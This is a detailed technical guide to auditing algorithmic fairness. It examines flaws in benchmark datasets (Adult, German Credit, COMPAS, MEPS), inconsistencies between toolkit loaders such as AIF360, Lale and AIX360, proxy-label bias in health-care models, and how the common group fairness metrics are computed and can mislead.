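AIF360 leaves numeric labels with two values unchanged. In German Credit, 1 means good credit and 2 means bad credit. In COMPAS, 1 means the person reoffended, so 0 is the favourable value. AIF360's metrics handle this correctly because the dataset object stores which value is favourable, but an auditor who exports the columns to another tool could get misleading results. Fairlearn's selection rate counts 1s by default, so on COMPAS labels it would report the rate of reoffending, and the group that looks better off in AIF360 would look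 worse off in Fairlearn.

### Adult's income cut-off

Careful loading can't repair a fault in the original file. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that used Adult. They traced its data to the 1994 Current Population Survey and rebuilt a slightly larger version of 49,531 rows, which includes each person's actual income. Adult records only whether income was above $50,000.

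That cut-off is high for 1994, when the median income was $26,000. It was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Someone who guessed "low income" for every Black person would have been right about 88% of the time. This explains why a standard model trained on Adult was 85% accurate overall but 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% for women. Models often do worse for disadvantaged groups, so Adult could give a misleading impression of which groups models make more errors on.

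Ding and colleagues then moved the cut-off between $6,000 and $70,000, training a new model each time, and found that the gaps in selection rates and true positive rates both changed substantially. They also tried three bias corrections, one for each stage at which a correction can act. Equalising selection rates reduced accuracy much more with a cut-off near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. A team that tested a correction only on Adult could therefore underestimate how much the correction would reduce accuracy on another problem.

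The Python package folktables was made to replace the Adult dataset. It builds datasets from the American Community Survey, a much larger US government survey. Its income task has about 1.66 million records for 2018, and other tasks cover health insurance, jobs, commuting and moving house. Users can choose a state and a year, and the choice of state matters because the effect of the same fairness correction varied greatly between states. The income task keeps the $50,000 cut-off so that it can stand in for Adult, but other cut-offs are available. Inflation has changed what $50,000 means, since about 37% of people in the 2018 data earned more than that, compared with about 24% in 1994.

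### German Credit's missing sex column

The German Credit data has a more basic error. *South German Credit* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 2019), a corrected version based on work by the statistician Ulrike Grömping, reports "severe errors" in the original explanation of the codes. One column combines sex and marital status. In the corrected explanation, code 2 covers both single men and women who are or have been married, so that code does not identify a borrower's sex.

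AIF360's default function for this dataset still labels everyone with that code as female, following the original explanation. Any gap between men and women in this data therefore compares two groups that don't correspond to men and women. The documentation still lists sex as a default protected attribute. An auditor can avoid the problem by making age the only protected attribute and dropping the sex column, which takes three arguments: `protected_attribute_names=['age']`, the matching privileged rule, and `features_to_drop=['personal_status', 'sex']`. The last one is necessary because the default function still adds a sex column, and the loader cannot build a numeric dataset while that text column remains.

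The records also date from 1973 to 1975, and the people who assembled them heavily oversampled bad loans, which make up 300 of the file's 1,000 loans. The base rates in this data therefore don't describe any actual group of borrowers.

### COMPAS: extra reoffenders and uncertain labels

The COMPAS loader reads a file that ProPublica built to follow defendants for two years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted these defendants by screening date and found a mistake. ProPublica's records of new offences ended around 1 April 2016, so defendants screened after 1 April 2014 did not have a full two years of follow-up. The file correctly left them out if they had not reoffended, but mistakenly kept them if they had.

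This added 998 people, all of them reoffenders, bringing the file to 7,214. Removing them lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants come from the same data, so both are probably too high.

The mistake does not change false positive rates, which depend only on people who did not reoffend, and it changes false negative rates only slightly. It does change the share of flagged people who reoffend and any metric built on base rates. Correcting it therefore affects ProPublica's main finding, about unequal error rates, less than it affects figures for how often people with high scores reoffend. A model trained on the uncorrected file would still overestimate reoffending.

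Other problems have no simple correction. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out that the data records new arrests, not new crimes. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, residents there are more likely to be arrested for the same behaviour. An equal opportunity difference of zero would then mean equal treatment of people with equal arrest records, who may have behaved differently. The race labels are also uncertain. Officers often assign them, and do so inconsistently, and the file treats Hispanic as a race. Bao and colleagues conclude that such data is poorly suited to benchmarking, or comparing algorithms on a shared dataset.

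The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) takes a milder view. It credits COMPAS with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness, but sees several limits to its continued use as a general test. Researchers still use it. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) tests for bias in both the data and the COMPAS predictions, using the same fairness criteria as earlier work to engage with that work on its own terms. Engaging with earlier work is a good reason to use COMPAS in a debate about COMPAS, but a weaker reason to use it as evidence that a new correction would help in a hospital.

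### The same dataset, processed in different ways

Shared loaders were meant to make studies comparable, but papers on the same dataset often use different versions of it. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) examined 142 publications that used 36 datasets, giving 280 pairs of paper and dataset. For each pair, they searched the paper, its appendices and any published code for the version of the data, the protected attributes, the label and the features.

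Half of the 262 cases with a prediction task did not give enough information to reconstruct the features with certainty. In 16%, a reader could not work out the label. Source code was available for only 39% of the 280 cases. Ten of the 22 publications that used German Credit reported taking sex or gender from it.

For COMPAS, 59 of 69 publications explained how they handled race, using eight different methods. Thirty-eight discarded some racial groups, 20 merged groups, and one kept the data as it was. Only that last paper treated Asian or Native American defendants separately, and in 53 cases only two groups remained. AIF360's default fits this pattern. Using two groups simplifies the mathematics and makes algorithms easier to compare. Very small groups also give unstable results, and Simson and colleagues accept that this problem has no easy solution. They recommend reporting uncertainty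 for small groups instead of removing them.

Simson and colleagues also used the Bank Marketing dataset to measure how much such choices matter. Nine papers had prepared this dataset in seven ways. The papers used two versions of the file, treated age, job or marital status as the protected attribute, and split age into two groups in three ways. The researchers trained the same 13 types of model on each of the seven prepared datasets, repeated this over ten random splits, and ranked the models by performance and by fairness, measured by the equalized odds difference.

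They then checked whether a model that ranked well on one version also ranked well on the others. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order every time, and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.75 for performance but only 0.04 for fairness, so knowing which model was fairest on one version was almost no help in predicting which would be fairest on another. This was also true of algorithms designed to be fair.

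Some of this instability is expected, because some of the seven versions differ in the protected attribute, and a model that is fair to young people may not be fair to unmarried people. The finding is more worrying where two papers study the same attribute and we would expect them to agree. The main sample ends in 2021 and covers research papers, not companies. A smaller check of papers from 2023 found largely the same habits, except that many had adopted folktables.

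An auditor's report should include the loading code, the arguments and the number of people left in each group after preprocessing, because "We tested on Bank Marketing" is not enough to identify the data.

### When a loader contradicts its documentation

Reading a loader's code can reveal errors in its documentation. Lale, another open-source library from IBM, has its own loaders for fairness datasets, including one for the mathematics grades of 395 students. IBM's *Source code for lale.lib.aif360.datasets* describes grades as running from 1 to 20 and grades of 10 or more as favourable, but the code below that description uses a threshold of 12. The new column is still named `g3_ge_10`, which reads as "grade 3 greater than or equal to 10".

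A student with a grade of 10 or 11 therefore passes according to the description and the column name, but fails in the data. The loader for Portuguese grades does use a pass mark of 10, so a comparison of the two subjects would apply a different pass mark to each. The description also gives a disparate impact ratio of 0.894 for mathematics, which a reader would assume is based on a pass mark of 10 and might not be able to reproduce.

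The same file contains a smaller error in an optional COMPAS function adapted from another project. The function groups time in jail into up to a week, up to three months, and longer, but the middle group starts above eight days, so someone who spent exactly eight days in jail is put in the group for more than three months. The function later drops this column, so the error has no effect there, but it could matter if someone copied the code and kept the column.

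Loaders can also handle the same dataset differently without either being wrong. AIF360's Bank Marketing loader treats the value "unknown" as missing and drops those customers, while according to Lale's description, its version has no missing values. The files differ too, since AIF360 expects a day-of-the-week column that Lale's version doesn't have. An auditor who switches between these libraries would be studying different sets of customers, even though the dataset has the same name.

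The R toolkit mlr3fairness includes COMPAS partly as a warning about biased measurement, which is more context than AIF360's loader gives. However, three lines in mlr3fairness's list of processing steps describe removing the records that ProPublica's filters keep. This is probably a wording mistake, but a reader who followed the list literally would discard almost every record.

### FairGround and stated defaults

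Simson, Fabris, Kern and colleagues (2025) later presented an alternative, FairGround, in *Bias Begins with Data*. It is a collection of 44 datasets with a Python package that downloads them from their original sources and prepares them, without distributing copies. Combining each dataset with its available protected attributes gives 136 scenarios. The datasets range from 118 records to more than 3.2 million, and each comes with notes on its origin, label and protected attributes.

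The package still has to make the same decisions as `StandardDataset`, but it offers a named set of options for each one:

- **Columns.** The default keeps frequently used features, the protected attributes and the label. The user can keep everything instead.
- **Missing values.** The default fills numeric gaps with the median and gives missing categories a placeholder. The user can drop the affected rows or columns instead.
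- **Label.** The default uses a preferred outcome if the notes name one. The user can divide the data into the most common outcome and the rest.
- **Protected attributes.** The default keeps several attributes separate and leaves their values alone. In the fully two-valued version of a dataset, the default combines them and merges groups into a majority and a minority.
- **Categories.** The default applies one-hot encoding and limits each text column to 200 different values, grouping the rarer ones together.

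On a dataset like Adult, the missing-value default would keep the people whom AIF360 removes. The user can also export the data after each stage of the pipeline, so a reviewer can see which step changed a group's size or base rate. Simson and colleagues intend the defaults as transparent starting points and do not present them as correct for every purpose.

Clear defaults can still be poor choices for a particular audit. Many correction algorithms accept only two groups, so FairGround's experiment used the two-valued version and merged smaller groups, a practice the earlier study had criticised. FairGround defines the majority group as the largest one, which may not be the historically advantaged group. Nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States. Filling gaps with the median also relies on a strong assumption. If an insurer's sickest patients were the ones with incomplete records,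 the median would make them look like average users of care, and the audit would include them without showing their need.

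## Preparing the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey step by step

Insurers rarely publish patient records, so a public tutorial about a care programme needs other data. MEPS is public, and AIF360 has a loader for it. The loader runs a MEPS-specific function before the general preprocessing routine. This function defines who counts as White and what counts as heavy use of care, and it selects which people stay in the data.

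### How the survey works

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the US health department, sponsors MEPS together with the National Center for Health Statistics. AHRQ's *2019 National Healthcare Quality and Disparities Report* (2020) describes three component surveys. AIF360 uses the core one, which collects data on households' health, medical visits, spending, insurance, income and employment. One person answers for everyone in the household. The survey covers civilians who live outside institutions, so it excludes people such as nursing home residents.

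Each year AHRQ starts a new sample of households, called a panel. It interviews each panel in five rounds over about two and a half years, and the answers cover two calendar years, so two panels overlap in any one year. In 2015, panel 19 was in its second year and panel 20 in its first, so the 2015 file combines rounds 3 to 5 of panel 19 with rounds 1 to 3 of panel 20.

AHRQ includes more Black, Hispanic, Asian and low-income people than their share of the population so that each group is large enough to study separately. This oversampling means that a simple count of the file does not represent the country, so AHRQ gives each person a survey weight to correct for it.

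Users have to download the survey file and accept AHRQ's terms, which limit use to statistical reporting and analysis. In AIF360's tutorial, a hypothetical company trains a scoring model on MEPS and deploys it. A real insurer should check the terms before doing the same.

### From 1,825 columns to 138

Panel 19 has 16,578 people and 1,825 columns before AIF360's preprocessing, according to the code of IBM's Lale library, and 15,830 people and 138 columns after it. The 138 columns come from 41 characteristics that AIF360 keeps by default. Five stay as single numeric columns: age, race, a physical health score, a mental health score and a score for psychological distress. The other 36, such as region, diagnoses and type of insurance, expand into 133 yes-or-no columns.

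Preparation removes 4.5% of the people in panel 19, 6.8% in panel 20 and 8.1% in panel 21. Most of those removed had unknown answers. AHRQ uses −7 for a refusal, −8 for "don't know" and −9 for an answer it could not ascertain, and none of those codes has a column in the prepared table.

This rule can exclude a whole family because of one incomplete answer. For many health questions, interviewers first ask whether anyone in the family has a problem, such as difficulty walking. If the respondent says yes but names nobody, AHRQ codes every family member as "don't know".

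Preparing the data changes the racial gap only slightly. IBM's Lale documentation reports the disparate impact ratio, which here is the share of heavy users among people not classed as White divided by the share among White people. Preparation lowers the ratio from 0.496 to 0.490 for panel 19 and from 0.462 to 0.451 for panel 21.

Lale also offers the unprepared table, without the five counts of care that make up the label. A model trained on all the remaining columns could still infer much of the label, because AHRQ's yearly files contain many other variables on care and spending.

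### White against everyone else

AIF360 counts a person as White only if the survey records their race as white and their ethnicity as non-Hispanic. Everyone else becomes "Non-White", including Black, Asian and American Indian people, people of more than one race, and Hispanic people who gave their race as white.

Pooling avoids very small groups but loses the benefit of oversampling. AHRQ's reports list five single races and a multiple-race category, and separate Hispanic from non-Hispanic people. AHRQ adjusts the survey weights to match national totals for Hispanic, Black, Asian and other people, so an auditor who kept those four groups would have weights designed for them.

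The loader's MEPS function contains both the race rule and the code that constructs the label, so to keep the racial groups separate, the auditor has to copy the whole function and change only the part about race. For very small groups, the auditor can follow AHRQ, which suppresses any estimate based on fewer than 100 people or with a standard error of at least 30% of the estimate.

AIF360 declares race as the only protected attribute in MEPS and treats sex as an ordinary input, so a standard audit would not report any gap between men and women. To measure one, the user has to take SEX off the list of columns to encode, add it to the protected attributes and choose the privileged group. Choosing that group is hard because the group that uses more care doesn't necessarily have an advantage. Women, for instance, may have more visits because of pregnancy.

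Race also remains among the 138 inputs, and AIF360's tutorial trains its models on all of them, even though its example of a legal constraint is that decisions about extra care must not depend on a patient's race.

A MEPS tutorial in AIX360, IBM's toolkit for explaining models, shows how race as an input can affect predictions. One of its models predicts yearly spending as a sum of simple rules, and it predicts about $890 less for a Black respondent than for a white respondent with the same other answers. If an insurer used predicted spending to allocate places, this difference would lower Black patients' chances of getting one.

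An auditor can delete the race column before training and still measure gaps, because AIF360 also stores the protected attribute separately. Deleting the column does not make the predictions independent of race, because poverty level, insurance type and region differ between racial groups and stay in the table.

### "Inapplicable" as a category

AHRQ uses the code −1, "inapplicable", when an interviewer had no reason to ask a question. AIF360 keeps people with this code and treats −1 as another answer. It expands 36 characteristics into yes-or-no columns, and 28 of them have a column for −1.

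The meaning of the code −1 depends on the question. Interviewers ask about arthritis, joint pain and cognitive limitations only for adults, so −1 marks children. They ask about attention deficit disorder only for ages 5 to 17, so −1 marks adults and children under 5. In the question about active military duty, code 4 means that the person is over 59. Several columns in the prepared table therefore indirectly encode age.

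This may not matter much for prediction, but it can mislead someone reading an explanation of the model. A reviewer might see that the attention deficit columns have a strong influence and conclude that the diagnosis matters, when the model is mostly using those columns to separate adults from children.

The −1 code is more troubling because AHRQ gives it to people who have died. Interviewers ask about difficulty walking for household members of any age, so some people marked in the `WLKLIM=-1` column may have died before the interview, and a model could learn to associate death with heavy use of care. Nobody choosing patients for a programme would have that information.

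The three numeric health scores cause a different problem. One of them, PCS42, measures physical health from 12 questions, and lower values mean poorer health. In the sample records that AIX360 prints, a 55-year-old in poor health scores 20.42 and a two-year-old has −1 because the child has no score. AIF360 leaves this column numeric, so the child appears to be in worse health than the sickest adult.

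AIF360's tutorial uses logistic regression, which gives each column a single coefficient, so the model cannot treat a physical health score of −1 as a special case, although other columns that mark children can partly compensate. AIX360's more flexible model shows how large the distortion is. Three of its rules add a total of about $8,280 to predicted spending for low physical health scores, and a separate rule subtracts $8,058 when the score is −1, which almost cancels them out.

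AHRQ tells analysts to check every variable for negative values and to replace them or mark them as missing before taking means or totals. An auditor could follow this advice by adding a column that shows whether a score exists and filling the gap with a neutral value. The auditor could instead limit the audit to adults, which also makes sense if the care programme doesn't accept children.

### Ten "visits" in a year

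To create the label, AIF360 adds up each person's office visits, outpatient visits, emergency room visits, nights in hospital and home health visits for the year. It gives the label 1 to anyone with a total of 10 or more and 0 to everyone else. According to its tutorial, 10 is roughly the average, and about 17% of the people in each dataset reach it.

The label measures utilization, not expenditure, despite the survey's name. Lale's version of the code overwrites `TOTEXP15`, the column for total spending in 2015, with the sum and then renames the column `UTILIZATION`.

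All five counts have equal weight, so ten nights in hospital count the same as ten routine appointments. Office visits include many that are not to doctors, who received 55% of in-person visits in 2015 (1,037 million of 1,870 million) by AHRQ's estimates. A person with a bad back and good insurance could reach the cut-off through physical therapy alone. AIF360 names the two groups "< 10 Visits" and ">= 10 Visits", so a chart would label someone with a single ten-night hospital stay as having ten or more visits.

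The auditor also has to choose a cut-off. An average is convenient, but a few very heavy users pull it far above the typical person. In AIX360's version of the data, for example, mean spending is $5,185 and median spending only $1,034. A programme with places for 3% of patients would serve a much smaller and sicker group than the 17% whom AIF360 labels as heavy users. The auditor should choose a cut-off that matches the number of places and then repeat the audit with others, since gaps between groups can change with the cut-off, as they did for income in the Adult data.

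AIF360 treats heavy use as the favourable label because the tutorial's model directs patients to extra care. An insurer that used the same prediction to raise premiums would have to reverse the label, which would change the size of the measured disparity as well as its direction. In the invented care figures, 20% of white patients and 10% of Black patients were heavy users, which gives a disparate impact ratio of 0.5. If light use were favourable, the ratio would be 90% divided by 80%, or 1.125, which looks like a much smaller difference although the records are identical.

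Many of the survey answers that the model uses describe people's health after the visits it is supposed to predict. The tutorial takes panel 19's data from round 5, the last interview, which took place in 2016. The questions in that round about health and limitations cover the period up to 31 December 2015, and the label counts care during 2015. Someone who had surgery in June and ten follow-up appointments may report poor health in round 5, and the model can use that report to "predict" the appointments.

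A care programme has to choose patients before they use the care, so a model tested this way could perform worse in use. AIX360 avoids part of the problem by taking most answers from the first interview round in the 2015 file. Predicting the second year of a panel from the first is cleaner. AHRQ's *MEPS HC-183* (2017) documents a file that the agency publishes for this purpose. The file follows 15,898 people in panel 19 through 2014 and 2015.

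### One panel with a weight made for two

AIF360 weights each person in panels 19 and 20 by PERWT15F, AHRQ's weight for 2015. The metrics use these weights, and the tutorial also uses them to train its models.

To build PERWT15F for the two panels together, AHRQ first weighted each panel separately to match national totals for region, urban or rural area, race and ethnicity, sex and age. It then multiplied panel 19's weights by 0.460 and panel 20's by 0.540, in proportion to their sample sizes, and adjusted the combined weights to the national totals again. The last adjustment added poverty status to the characteristics being matched.

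The 2015 weights represent about 321 million people in total, but panel 19 should account for only about 148 million of them. If an audit used only panel 19's weights to estimate how many Americans a disparity affects, the estimate would be too low by more than half.

Rates and ratios are much less affected, because multiplying everyone's weight by 0.460 scales the top and bottom of a fraction equally. But AHRQ matched poverty status only for the two panels combined, so panel 19 alone may contain too many or too few poor people. Poverty is related to both race and use of care, so this could shift the disparate impact ratio a little.

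An auditor has two good alternatives. One is to combine panels 19 and 20, which is how AHRQ designed the weight to be used. The other is to use the two-year file, which includes LONGWT, a weight made for panel 19 alone. LONGWT represents people the survey covers over both years, a slightly different population from that of 2015.

The ratios in the prepared data show how much weighting can matter:

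| Panel | Year | Disparate impact ratio in AIF360's tutorial | Ratio in IBM's Lale documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 2015 | 0.48 (training half only) | 0.490 |
| 20 | 2015 | 0.55 | 0.488 |
| 21 | 2016 | 0.48 | 0.451 |

In each case, people outside the White group are roughly half as likely as White people to be heavy users of care. This gap is in the records before anyone trains a model.

The two sets of figures describe the same prepared tables, except that the tutorial's figure for panel 19 covers a random half of the people. The figures most likely differ because Lale returns the features and labels without the survey weights. Panel 20 looks noticeably more equal than panel 19 in the weighted figures, but the two panels are almost identical in the other set.

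Both panels describe the same country in the same year, so 0.48 and 0.55 are two estimates of the same quantity. An auditor needs standard errors to judge whether the difference is more than chance, but AIF360's loader removes the information required to calculate them.

MEPS samples people in clusters within 165 groups called strata. People from the same cluster tend to resemble each other, so the sample provides less information than an independent sample of the same size. AHRQ tells analysts to use the columns VARSTR and VARPSU, which identify each person's stratum and cluster, but neither is on AIF360's list of columns to keep.

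Without these columns, a standard formula or an ordinary bootstrap treats the 15,830 people as independent. The resulting confidence intervals are usually too narrow, so an auditor may report noise as a difference between two panels or two models. The user can restore both columns through `features_to_keep`, but must then remove them from the inputs before training, because the loader would pass them to the model as ordinary numbers.

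The default list also leaves out the household identifier. The tutorial splits panel 19 at random into training, validation and test sets, so members of one family can end up in different sets. They share a region and a poverty level, and one person answered the survey for all of them. Test results may therefore look slightly better than they would for new households. Splitting by household would prevent this.

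### AIX360's version of the same survey

IBM made different choices when it prepared MEPS for AIX360. Both toolkits start from AHRQ's 2015 file, but the results have little in common.

| Decision | AIF360, panel 19 | AIX360 |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 19 only | 19 and 20 together |
| People | 15,830 | 18,350 |
| Racial groups | Non-Hispanic white against everyone else | Non-Hispanic white and non-Hispanic Black; others removed |
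| Outcome | 10 or more "visits" | Spending in dollars |
| Most health answers | End of the year | Start of the year |
| Education | Left out | Included |
| Survey weights | Used in metrics and training | Loaded, then dropped in the tutorial |

AIX360 keeps 52% of the 35,427 people in the two panels. It removes Hispanic, Asian and other respondents, as well as records with negative codes in some variables. The code −1 remains in other variables, as the two-year-old's record shows.

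AIX360's racial comparison is easier to interpret because it does not pool several groups into one. However, its data include no Hispanic or Asian patients, so they cannot be used to study those groups or to train a model on examples from them. Neither version would be adequate for an insurer that serves all of these groups and must report on each.

AIX360 keeps the spending variable in dollars, so the user chooses the cut-off. When its tutorial needs a yes-or-no outcome, it defines high cost as spending above the mean. This group is 21.5% of people and differs from AIF360's 17%.

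### Use of care as a proxy for need

Neither version of the data records who needs more care, so health care use and spending serve as proxy labels, which are recorded outcomes that stand in for need. A proxy works well if it relates to need in the same way for every group, so it fails when one group gets less care for the same illness.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested this directly in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, their study of the commercial algorithm that predicted costs. They identified all primary care patients at a large academic hospital who were in certain insurance contracts from 2013 to 2015. The sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white with no other race or ethnicity. About 71% had commercial insurance and the rest had Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people.

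The algorithm used insurance claims from one year to give each patient a risk score for the next. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctor to consider enrolling them.

Most outside auditors have only the algorithm's score and the outcome it predicts. Obermeyer and colleagues also had the patients' medical records, with diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs, so they could check whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill. They chose this form of calibration because it was closest to how the hospital used the score.

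At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among white patients. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to qualify. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that the score predicted costs, its stated task, equally well for both groups. An auditor who only compared predicted with actual costs would have found nothing wrong.

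AIF360's label counts care instead of dollars, which might seem to avoid the problem. The averages that Obermeyer and colleagues report for their patients suggest otherwise:

| Average per patient per year | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic illnesses | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Cost | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Days in hospital | 0.50 | 0.78 |

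Adding the last three rows, much as AIF360 does, gives 5.63 for white patients and 5.44 for Black patients. By this count, Black patients received slightly less care despite having 58% more chronic illnesses. Averages are not enough to work out how many people in each group would pass a cut-off of 10, and the table has no row for home health visits. But outpatient visits make up about 80% or more of each group's total, so they largely determine who counts as a heavy user, and Black patients had fewer of them.

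By contrast, emergency visits and hospital days are both higher for Black patients. Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey*, describe these measures as somewhat better proxies for health than spending. An auditor could build a label from them alone, but they often result from failures in earlier care, so a programme guided by them might reach patients late.

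In the hospital study, every patient had insurance and a primary care doctor. MEPS also includes uninsured people, so the link between illness and care may be weaker in MEPS. Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy found average yearly spending in panel 20 of about $4,000 for Black people and $5,900 for white people, although the Black respondents rated their own health as slightly worse.

The inputs can add to the problem. In AIX360's spending model, income below $10,000 lowers predicted cost by about $1,000, and having no income lowers it by about another $1,000. The tutorial suggests that people with little money seek less care because they cannot pay their share. Private insurance raises the prediction by about $960. These patterns help the model predict spending, but they would move poor patients down a list of people who need help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*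 uses the same commercial algorithm to argue that adding inputs can make a model worse when its label is a biased proxy. AIF360's default list includes both poverty level and insurance.

Diagnoses have a similar weakness. MEPS asks whether a person has ever received a diagnosis of a condition such as asthma or arthritis, and someone who never sees a doctor will have no diagnosis to report. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* cites a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These predictors have no real connection with stroke, but they identify people who use a lot of health care.

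### A "fair" model of the wrong outcome

In the invented care figures, the equal opportunity difference is 0, but the true gap could be large if care use is a biased proxy for need. Suppose 200 patients in each group really need extra care. Among the white patients, these are exactly the 200 heavy users, and the model finds 120 of them, or 60%. Among the Black patients, only 100 of the 200 used a lot of care, and the other 100 were just as ill but rarely saw a doctor.

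The model found 60 of the Black heavy users and also flagged 40 Black patients who used little care. If none of those 40 was ill, the model reached 30% of the Black patients in need, and if all of them were ill, it reached 50%. The true gap is between 10 and 30 percentage points, but the toolkit reports no gap because it counts each ill patient who stayed away from the doctor as a correct "no".

Metrics based on selection rates are less affected by bias in the label because they do not compare predictions with it. An insurer could give places to equal shares of Black and white patients regardless of their recorded use of care. But the model would still rank patients within each group by expected use of care, so the places might go to the Black patients with the best access to doctors rather than the sickest.

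Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the problem because they had a second source of information about illness. MEPS allows a weaker version of the same check. After training a model on visits, the auditor can group people by model score and, within each group, compare self-rated health, physical health score and number of diagnosed conditions by race. These measures are also imperfect, because people judge their own health by different standards and the physical score covers only adults. But if racial groups with the same model score differ clearly on all of them, the label is probably at fault, and correcting the model's error rates against that label would not help.

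Changing the label is usually the better remedy. The study of racial bias in health care datasets compared three labels for the care programme: total cost, avoidable cost and number of active chronic conditions. An insurer with medical records could do the same. Even a perfect measure of illness might not identify the patients who would benefit most from the programme. Health systems assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs, but some moderately ill patients may gain much more from an extra nurse or appointment than some very ill ones. Testing that assumption requires data on how patients fared with and without the programme, which MEPS does not have.

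## Computing bias metrics, and why two toolkits can disagree

Once an auditor has decided on the labels and the groups, a toolkit can compute bias metrics in seconds. Two toolkits may still give different figures for the same predictions, and the difference can be large enough to change the audit's conclusion.

In an invented example, the insurer tests a model for the care programme on 1,000 patients. A place in the programme is the favourable label, and the recorded outcome is again heavy use of care.

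| | Unprivileged group | Privileged group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 400 | 600 |
| Heavy users, flagged (true positives) | 24 | 105 |
| Heavy users, not flagged (false negatives) | 24 | 45 |
| Light users, flagged (false positives) | 88 | 45 |
| Light users, not flagged (true negatives) | 264 | 405 |

### What the "over 70 metrics" are

Bellamy and colleagues counted 71 metrics in AIF360. A later O'Reilly book chapter, *Understanding and Measuring Bias with AIF 360*, counts 77, and Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) put the number at 45 in *Fair Enough*. The totals depend on what counts as a separate metric, because most of the metrics come from a few rates that can be calculated from the table above.

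| Rate | Formula | Unprivileged | Privileged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (TP + FN) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 0.79 | 0.30 |
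| False omission rate | FN / (FN + TN) | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Error rate | (FP + FN) / everyone | 0.28 | 0.15 |

AIF360 can compute each rate for everyone, the privileged group or the unprivileged group, which gives 24 numbers. It also has seven named functions that subtract one group's rate from the other's and six that divide one group's rate by the other's.

Much of the rest of the list repeats these. `equal_opportunity_difference` is another name for `true_positive_rate_difference`, `mean_difference` is the same as the statistical parity difference, and both `recall` and `sensitivity` return the true positive rate. Nine entries are versions of one inequality formula, and several others are counts, such as the number of false positives.

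A group's four counts add up to its size, so if an auditor reports each group's base rate, TPR and FPR, a reader can work out every other rate in the table. For this model, those three rates are 0.12, 0.50 and 0.25 for the unprivileged group and 0.25, 0.70 and 0.10 for the privileged group.

Majumder and colleagues tested how much 30 metrics from AIF360 overlap in practice by running them on seven datasets, with several bias corrections and 25 repetitions. The 26 metrics that compare predictions with records fell into seven clusters, and the four that describe a dataset fell into three. The metrics often disagreed markedly about whether a model was biased. The researchers advise users to decide which type of fairness they want and test one metric from its cluster.

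That is a sensible way to shorten a report, but the clusters come from seven particular datasets, and metrics that move together on those may not do so on others. Bellamy and colleagues noticed that the statistical parity difference, disparate impact ratio, average odds difference and equal opportunity difference seemed to be correlated in their experiment on race in the Adult data. On the invented model, three of those four metrics are close to their fair values and one is not.

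### The main group metrics

In the formulas below, *u* stands for the unprivileged group, *p* for the privileged group and SR for the selection rate.

| Metric | Formula | Result | Value if equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | SR*u* − SR*p* | 0.28 − 0.25 = +0.03 | 0 |
| Disparate impact ratio | SR*u* / SR*p* | 0.28 / 0.25 = 1.12 | 1 |
| Average odds difference | ½ [(FPR*u* − FPR*p*) + (TPR*u* − TPR*p*)] | ½ (0.15 − 0.20) = −0.025 | 0 |
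| Equal opportunity difference | TPR*u* − TPR*p* | 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20 | 0 |
| Predictive parity gap | PPV*u* − PPV*p* | 0.21 − 0.70 = −0.49 | 0 |

AIF360 has no function with the name of the last metric, but its false discovery rate difference gives the same gap with the opposite sign.

An auditor who stopped after the first three rows would probably approve the model, since it selects a slightly larger share of the unprivileged group. The last two rows show that it misses half of the heavy users in that group, compared with 30% in the privileged group. Only 21% of the unprivileged patients it flags are heavy users, so its selections are much less accurate for that group.

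An identity explains why the precision gap is so large. In each group, the selection rate times the PPV equals the base rate times the TPR, because both products are the share of the group who are true positives. For the unprivileged group, 0.28 × 0.214 and 0.12 × 0.50 both come to 0.06. This group's base rate is about half the privileged group's, so a model that selects equal shares of both groups must have a lower TPR or a lower PPV in one of them. This model has a lower TPR and a lower PPV in the unprivileged group.

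Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* quotes a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan that describes the same pattern in hiring. A company has equal selection rates for two groups but hires carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The second group's hires perform worse, and the group acquires a bad track record.

### When two gaps cancel

The average odds difference is close to 0 because the unprivileged group's false positive rate is 15 points higher and its true positive rate is 20 points lower, so the two differences nearly cancel. A value of 0 does not show that both rates are equal across groups, the condition called equality of odds, although AIF360's documentation states that it does. If the model wrongly flagged about 18 more light users in the unprivileged group, the average would be almost exactly 0 even though the model had become worse.

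AIF360's formula can be defended on the grounds that a positive value, in the toolkit's terms, means more benefit for the unprivileged group, and a patient who gets a place without needing it has still received something. Extra undeserved places can then balance missed deserved ones, but they go to different patients. The 24 heavy users whom the model missed gain nothing from the 88 places that went to light users.

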